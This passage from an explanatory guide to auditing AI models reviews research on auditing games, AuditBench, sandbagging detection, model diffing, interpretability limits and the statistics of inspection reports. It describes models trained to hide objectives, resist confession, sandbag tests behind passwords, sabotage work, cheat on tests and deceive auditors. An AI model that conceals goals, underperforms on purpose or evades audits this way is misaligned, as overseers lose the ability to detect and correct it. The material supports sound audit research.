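To win, a team had to find the objective behind the model's habits, not just notice a habit such as the chocolate. Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts that made the model respond outside its usual role, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had only API access and failed. It could not read the planted documents or examine activations, and the model did not reveal its objective when asked. Differences in skill or luck may also have affected the results.

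### Repeating the game with AI agents

Human teams can play each game only once, because they then know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the game, since they can start afresh any number of times. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Its most common mistake was sticking to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

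Pooling helped less than one might expect. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step often failed to recognise a correct answer. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may not be representative of other models.

Interpretability tools and data search were both important for winning. However, the sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents failed with an autoencoder trained without those documents, and worry that sparse autoencoders may work partly as a complicated way to search training data. If so, an inspector who can search the data directly may gain little from a sparse autoencoder.

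Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder on general text only. Their agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the original study. Agents could find the objective by talking to the model and using the NLA, without access to the planted documents. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed unexpected chocolate in it, and found the phrase "known reward model biases" in the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the model's habits.

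The NLA had an important advantage because it started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents. Any inspector with the weights could do the same. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the older rules had undervalued. That change seems fair, but it and the new agent mean the results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 13% and 42%. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

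Access to more training data sometimes made the agents perform worse. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the planted documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched the data from that stage. An inspector with complete access could easily make the same mistake.

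Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it. To make it generate text outside its usual role, they had it write the user's next message or continue a text about "the assistant". These methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, in the original study, but both rates were near zero in the copy.

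A sparse autoencoder trained without the planted documents contained a promising feature, which was active both when the copy acted on its biases and on the documents that described them. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. An inspector who read a label based on that text might well have ignored the feature. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a blind game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone win.

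### AuditBench

A tool that works on one model with a planted behaviour may fail on another. To allow broader comparisons, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models trained to have 14 hidden behaviours between them. These include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from 40,000 documents that described it, and two from conversations that displayed it. Within each pair, one model learned to hide the behaviour by imitating answers that didn't confess. The other learned to hide it through KTO, a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before the models learned to hide their behaviours, those trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations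 on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The inspector was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran this 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

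| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with many prompts written automatically | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many prompts written automatically | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with many prompts written automatically | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
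| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. The three best tools all work from outside the model. Their advantage came from the automatic prompts, since the same techniques did no better than chat alone when the agent had to write the prompts.

White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. Averaged over five such tools, the success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training, it stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, the stronger concealment method, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which combined conversations with KTO, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

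Some tools did much better on particular behaviours than these averages suggest. One set of models is sceptical of proposed AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On an easy version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools. For the models that flatter Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the easier versions of these models write users' messages, they often wrote as someone from Anthropic. This suggested what to test, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

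The scoring is generous because it doesn't penalise nine wrong guesses if a tenth is correct. Such a list would not be very useful to a developer. The main results also come from one base model, so they don't show whether white-box tools would do better on a different model or when used by a stronger agent.

### Why useful evidence may not help

Some tools produced accurate evidence when researchers checked their output directly, but didn't help the agent find more behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

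Evidence can get lost between a tool's output and the agent's conclusion. If a tool reveals the behaviour in 80% of its outputs, and the agent uses the tool in half of its runs and draws the right conclusion half the time when it sees that evidence, the tool leads to success in only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of runs. That gain may be smaller if the tool distracts the agent from simpler methods.

All three problems occurred in *AuditBench*. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it had Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model only about a third as often as usual. Petri mostly looks for sabotage, so many of the agent's remaining questions tested ideas unrelated to the planted behaviours, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty led models to report problems they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false leads.

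Even relevant evidence was sometimes too indirect to lead the agent to the planted behaviour. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder produced features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked generic questions about coding. To find the cheating, it needed to give the model an impossible problem and inspect the code.

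The gap may shrink as agents improve, and a human expert might have understood the features better. But a developer or inspector who cites a tool's accuracy should also show that people or agents reach better conclusions with it. The natural language autoencoder passed this kind of test on the Marks model.

### Hiding ability instead of behaviour

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging can be hard to detect because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like a genuine one. It matters to inspectors because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

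*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other team had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging, giving at least 90% to those that were and at most 50% to the harmless ones. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, and another 80 with training allowed.

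The sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate a much smaller Llama model, so they made the kinds of mistakes a real but weaker model would make. Two of the harmless models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

| Model | What it was | Confidence in sandbagging without training | Confidence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
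| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A small Llama model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The inspectors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing would have given two or three on average. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The scoring rules may have encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence, but they still ranked Cedar as the least suspicious model.

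Deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but double negatives also raised the scores, and the inspectors didn't trust the probes enough to override what they saw in the transcripts. They would probably have made better predictions if they had relied on the probes more. This is another case where useful evidence didn't change the conclusion, even though these inspectors were human experts.

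The inspectors identified Cedar by fine-tuning. They trained each model they had time for on one correct solution from a test and measured how much its score on that test rose. Cedar improved sharply. Baobab also improved by 10 percentage points on a set of science questions, so the inspectors remained suspicious of it. They had no time to try the method on the hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues later did and found that Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

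Training on correct solutions brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, so it may be more useful for measuring ability than for proving deceit. An inspector who only needs to know what a model can do could use the score after training, regardless of what caused the earlier score. But underperformance that depends on a password may be easier to train away than underperformance that a model develops on its own.

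A game at Anthropic with an easier target had a much better outcome. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. Within two hours, a researcher who normally audits Claude models identified all three saboteurs and cleared two harmless models.

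The researcher had a summary report and about 2,100 transcripts per model from an automated tester. The summary alone would have exposed only one saboteur. The tester's notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but the tester lost this information when it combined thousands of notes, many of which described other odd behaviour. The researcher found the remaining two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. In one, a model said explicitly that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic, so the result is weak evidence about models that conceal such goals.

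Models instructed to deceive have also misled both black-box and white-box audits, as *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers often release a new model made by training an earlier one further. An inspector with access to both can look for what changed, which may be a much smaller task than examining the new model alone.

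Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with logits, or next-token scores. They run both versions on the same ordinary text and subtract:

Δ(v) = new logit for token v − old logit for token v

The method records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then counts which tokens appear most often. The recommended settings cover 1,000 passages with 30 positions in each, or 30,000 comparisons.

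The method can detect changes that almost never affect the model's writing. Suppose the old version gives "the" a logit of 8 and "chocolate" a logit of 1, and the new version raises "chocolate" to 2.5. "The" is still about 245 times more likely than "chocolate", so sampled text would rarely reveal the change, but comparing the logits shows the difference of 1.5 directly.

On the open copy of the Marks model, the most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. Kocher and colleagues could connect the tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases. Different texts revealed different biases. For Spanish and multilingual text, the tokens included names of colours, which matched a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers.

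This is an impressive result for a method that reads no activations, but Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases when they connected the tokens to them, so the tokens are best treated as leads. An inspector who saw "Chocolate" would know to ask for recipes. "Kotlin" would be harder to use, because the planted bias concerns one specific feature of the language.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two more methods for comparing a model with its earlier version. The first isolates the main direction in which training changed the weights. On *AuditBench*, it did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but little better than the baseline on models trained on conversations. The second amplifies the differences between the two models' logits. It performed as well as the first and can also work without the earlier version, by comparing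 the model with a copy that has a safety prompt.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compare how quickly models learn. They train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small, random share of the adjustable numbers. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden context, this limited training may be enough to bring it out everywhere. They measure the effect with a ratio:

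R = score after limited training / score after full training

If a judge rates the behaviour at 32 after limited training and 50 after full training, R is 0.64. The values to compare it with come from other models or from other behaviours in the same model.

This method separated seven *AuditBench* models from the ordinary model they came from. The inspector must already suspect the behaviour, or something related to it, but doesn't have to know what triggers it. If the share of numbers is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, even a model without the behaviour learns it quickly. Kane and colleagues chose *AuditBench* models that clearly showed their behaviour and didn't test the method in a realistic audit.

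They also tested the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the numbers trainable, R was 0.64 for false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Gemma 3, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, from two models that don't.

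### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

These games depend on planted behaviours being a fair substitute for ones that arise during ordinary training. Some researchers think planted behaviours are too easy to find. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a model trained on one narrow subject carries unrealistically clear traces of it. A model trained on false facts about baking, for instance, may favour the word "cake" in unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once, which could hide such traces. Mixing in unrelated data weakened an older method that compares activations. *Diff Mining* still did better than that method when there was twice as much unrelated data as planted data, but a real training run would dilute the signal far more.

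Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than ones that arise naturally. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models didn't have to reason about it. A model that reached sandbagging through its own reasoning might reveal this in its chain of thought. Models deliberately trained not to confess may likewise conceal a behaviour better than models that learned to conceal it by accident.

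The training can also damage a model in ways that distort the results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a published set of small models that follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Their training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Questioning such a model will fail, but that doesn't show that questioning would fail on a model that can still hold a conversation.

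Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which compares ways of planting the same harmless quirks. The logit lens, a tool that turns activations from a middle layer directly into likely tokens, revealed more about the models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Researchers who test a tool on poorly made models could therefore reject it even though it works on well-made ones.

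They suggest a simple repair, which is to average the altered weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

The planted behaviour is strongest at q = 1 and absent at q = 0. The builder looks for a value in between that keeps the behaviour while restoring most of the model's ordinary abilities.

The case for planted behaviours is that nothing else provides known answers against which to check an inspection method. In an ordinary model, nobody knows how many problems remain undiscovered, so nobody can calculate what share an inspector found. Sheshadri and colleagues also argue that the Marks model is realistic in one important respect, because models do learn to exploit flaws in the systems that score them. The open copy of the Marks model exploited biases it had never practised exploiting, as a model with a real objective of that kind would.

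Methods tested on models with planted behaviours have also found behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's automated tester found 7 of 10 planted behaviours and uncovered unplanned ones in Claude 4 before its release. Natural language autoencoders led researchers to the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's language switching. These successes show that the methods can transfer to real problems, but they don't show how often the methods succeed.

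Success rates in *AuditBench* varied with how the researchers built the test models, which is a reason to distrust any single rate. Text completion with automatic prompts found more than 80% of behaviours in models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models, even though they were given the same list of behaviours. An inspector who cites a tool's success rate should say how the test models were built, and should prefer tools that work across several kinds. Nobody yet knows which kind is closest to a model that developed a hidden objective by itself.

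## What an inspection report can claim

After testing, inspectors have to write conclusions that other people will rely on. Inspectors of the bank's loan model, for example, might want to report that it uses applicants' gender on the applications they tested, that it sometimes gives false reasons for a refusal, that it rarely does so, or that it never does. Internal evidence supports some of these conclusions much better than others, and the table lists them from best supported to worst.

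| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | How it can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism operates on these inputs | An intervention on those inputs, with controls | The components matter for some other reason |
| A property is present | At least one confirmed case | The detector responds to something else |
| A property is rare | A random sample of relevant inputs and a known detection rate | The sample leaves out the inputs that matter |
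| A property is absent | Complete coverage of possible inputs, or a proof | The search missed it |

Inspectors can use the cases they have examined to support a claim about a mechanism or a claim that something is present, but a claim that something is rare or absent also covers cases they have not examined.

A confirmed failure is much more informative than a clean result when the question is whether a model can do something at all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses the difference as odds. If the procedure for confirming a failure is wrong 1% of the time, a confirmed failure can multiply the odds that the model has the ability by 100. If the ability rarely appears, a clean result leaves the odds almost unchanged, because a model with the ability would usually pass too.

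### What it takes to find a mechanism

In an experiment from Goodfire's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after the researchers removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had no such effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much a result like this establishes. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

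In one experiment, a model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also made almost no difference, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The answer therefore depended on a constant signal from them. Nothing suggested that they stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, though an inspector who had only set them to zero might conclude that they did.

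Yavuz then gave three other models two-step questions like the *Lion King* riddle. In 28 of 32 cases, copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Copying random neurons never did this. In 17 of the 28 cases, however, the 12 neurons included two non-overlapping sets that could each cause the switch. The effect carried over to rephrased versions of a question but was much weaker on other questions. An inspector with these results could report that the neurons are enough to change this answer, but not that they are the only ones that could.

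### When several explanations fit

An explanation is non-identifiable if other, incompatible explanations pass the same tests equally well. Suppose a tiny network has to output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. Logicians call this function XOR. The network computes two intermediate numbers, P and Q, and then the output:

P = max(0, 2A − B)

Q = max(0, 2B − A)

output = |P − Q| / 2

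| A | B | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One inspector counts any positive number as "on". P is then on whenever A is 1, and Q is on whenever B is 1, so this inspector reports that the network carries both inputs forward and compares them at the end. A second inspector counts only a 2 as "on". P then means "A without B" and Q means "B without A", so this inspector reports that the network detects each case separately and then checks whether either occurred. Both accounts give the right output for all four inputs.

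An intervention can help decide between the two accounts. If the inspectors run the network with only B on and copy in P = 2 from the run with only A on, P and Q are equal and the output is 0. The comparison account predicts this output, but the two-case account predicts 1.

More than one explanation of a network can pass every intervention test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also searched for places in the network where each of two candidate algorithms might be running, and found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

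Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number, so how many interpretations a large language model would have is hard to predict. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why.

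Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so there must be more than one. "The model finds the state, then its capital" and a full list of the features involved can both be correct. Contradictions are more serious. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly correct but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare.

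The analyst's choices can greatly affect the result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". For seven choices, such as how to remove a connection and how to score the result, Mahale took the options from published work and ran 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contributed most and how many components were involved.

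Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that many components in the early layers were responsible, and the next most common was that a few in the late layers were. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, 27% of pairs still gave different layers.

These figures come from one small model and one task. A third of the circuits had only ten connections and were right only about half the time, so their disagreement isn't surprising. But even the larger, more accurate circuits had little overlap in which examples they got wrong.

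In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using prompts with words of different frequencies. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of prompt also worked on the others, and a shared core accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. An inspector who finds two different circuits should therefore test each on the other's inputs before concluding that the model has two mechanisms.

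One reply to non-identifiability is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues note that two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts support for intervention among the main virtues of a mechanistic explanation. If suppressing a feature reliably stops a model from ignoring its tools, an engineer can use that result even if another explanation fits equally well.

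This reply works as long as the rival explanations lead to the same predictions in the situations that matter. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may be refusing because it recognised the danger or only because it recognised the test, and these two explanations lead to opposite predictions about real use. Inspectors therefore have to rule out alternatives that would change their conclusion about safety, even if other explanations remain possible.

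### How rare is "rare"?

Suppose the inspectors check 3,000 randomly chosen refusals from the loan model and find no false reasons. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean samples, the inspectors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, or one refusal in 1,000. They would need only about 300 to rule out a rate of 1%. Clean results are therefore good evidence against common failures. Kaur objects to critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether.

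The bound holds only for inputs like those sampled. If the model lies only to applicants who mention a lawyer, and none of the 3,000 did, the result puts no limit on how often it lies to such applicants. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were roughly three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. The bound also may not hold outside the test if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested.

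Related prompts also count for less than independent ones. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts in each related group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the inspectors wrote 3,000 prompts by making 25 variations on each of 120 templates, and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is about 880, which raises the upper limit from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

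The inspectors' method may also miss cases. If it detects a share s of the false reasons, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). A method that catches half of them gives a limit of 0.2% from 3,000 samples. If nobody has measured s, readers can't calculate a limit. Kaur recommends measuring s on a model known to have the problem, and reports that developers often build such models but almost never publish the detection rate.

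Even a low failure rate can produce many failures. A limit of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 false reasons in a million refusals. If a system makes 1,000 independent attempts at a task, a 0.1% failure rate per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) therefore treats the risk of a long campaign as a separate question, which can be answered from a clean test record only with further assumptions.

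### Why absence is hardest to show

If a behaviour never appears in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which never reaches zero. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million tests, and they could all still miss a behaviour with a secret trigger. Looking inside the model can help, but probes and feature lists are also incomplete. Theoretical work has shown that some hidden behaviours can be undetectable to any inspector with realistic computing power.

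An inspector can still say how much a failed search should change someone's mind. Suppose that before the search there is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden objective, and that the search would find such an objective 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

If the search would succeed only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 15% instead. Inspectors would have to estimate these detection rates from models with planted behaviours. No single rate estimated this way is reliable, so a report should show the result for several plausible rates.

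Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of such trials, tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. Readers of an inspection report can ask similar questions about the prompts and methods the inspectors used and the time they spent.

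### When a report cites the wrong evidence

A report can cite a lot of internal evidence without depending on any of it. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this by supplying evidence from the wrong case. A language model with 7 billion weights acted as the auditor and reported on the obligations, rights or exceptions in 60 passages from laws and policies on AI, such as the EU's AI Act. It wrote ten reports on each passage, 600 in total, with only the supplied evidence changing between the ten.

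The internal evidence came from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. It included sparse autoencoder features, likely tokens at intermediate layers, steering results and short hypotheses about what the activations meant. In the control condition, the auditor received the right passage with internal evidence from a different passage, without being told about the switch. Five human reviewers helped write reference answers and score 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except the last.

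| Evidence added to the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes from the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited the evidence almost as often when it was wrong (9.7 citations per report) as when it was right (10.1). Of the 60 reports based on the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness but got the worst score for misuse. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have accepted most of the 39, because the auditor could reach those conclusions by reading the passage.

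Combining text and internal evidence gave the most useful reports, but that package also contained the most material, so the study doesn't show why it worked better. Yoo also ran a separate intervention test on Gemma, using simple questions about obligations and authority. Yoo found a causal effect for the questions about obligations, at two layers, but it disappeared when the prompt was reworded. The labels the auditor cited were much broader than this test supported.

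The auditor was a small language model, and human inspectors might be more careful. The answers were also in the passages, so internal evidence could add little, whereas in a search for a hidden objective it may be the only evidence available. Inspectors can still use the same control by giving a colleague, or the AI system that drafts their reports, records from an unrelated transcript. If the draft reaches the same conclusion with equal confidence, the internal evidence wasn't supporting it.

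### What a checkable finding contains

For another team to check a finding, the report has to give enough detail to repeat the work or to identify what prevents anyone from repeating it:

- **Model:** the hash of the weights, the system prompt, any filters or steering, and the date. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* recommends a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact version that produced it.
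- **Inputs:** how many there were, how the inspectors chose them, and which kinds they left out.
- **Location:** the layer and token positions.
- **Tool:** its version and settings, and how many other reasonable settings gave the same answer. Mahale suggests a minimum share of agreement, and the circuits in that study fell well short of even an 80% standard.
- **Baseline:** the result for random directions, text alone or a randomised model. Lan and colleagues list missing checks of this kind among the common pitfalls of interpretability research.
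- **Intervention:** what the inspectors changed, by how much, and what happened.
- **Error rates:** how often the same procedure found planted cases and how often it accused harmless models.
- **Withheld material:** what the developer refused or redacted, and which conclusions this affects.

Here is a weak finding about an imaginary loan model:

> White-box analysis confirmed that the model does not use gender when it assesses loan applications.

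Readers can't tell which model the inspectors examined, what they did to it, or whether their method would have noticed the problem. The claim also covers every possible application. With the same results, the inspectors could support this version:

> The inspectors examined the model with the weight hash beginning 7c1e90, using the bank's system prompt of November 2, 2026. They randomly sampled 3,000 personal loan applications from October 2026. At layer 40, on the last token of each application, they replaced the component along the gender direction with its average value, using version 1.3 of their probe. No decision changed. Replacing the component along each of ten random directions changed between zero and two decisions. The procedure flagged 14 of 20 models trained to use gender covertly and 1 of 20 harmless models. The developer withheld the training data and did not permit interventions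 at other layers. On similar applications, replacing the gender component would probably change fewer than one decision in 1,000. The model could still use gender through another direction, at another layer or on business loans.

Readers of the longer version learn that the procedure missed 6 of the 20 planted cases, which is an important weakness. The inspectors could follow up by changing the stated gender in each application and checking whether the decisions change, which requires no internal access. If they do change, the model uses gender in some way that the procedure missed.

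A report with several findings should give a confidence level for each one. In an example from *AI Forensics*, the investigating firm reports high confidence that faulty training data caused an assistant's misconduct, because the model's provider had examined the weights and data. The firm reports only low confidence in what outsiders could infer from the assistant's behaviour, because the model has changed since the incident.

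Brundage and colleagues propose that findings have explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For the loan model, the conditions would include the weights, the system prompt and the kind of applicant. If the bank started using the model for mortgages, the finding about personal loans would still be true, but the bank could not cite it as evidence about mortgage decisions until the inspectors had tested those too.
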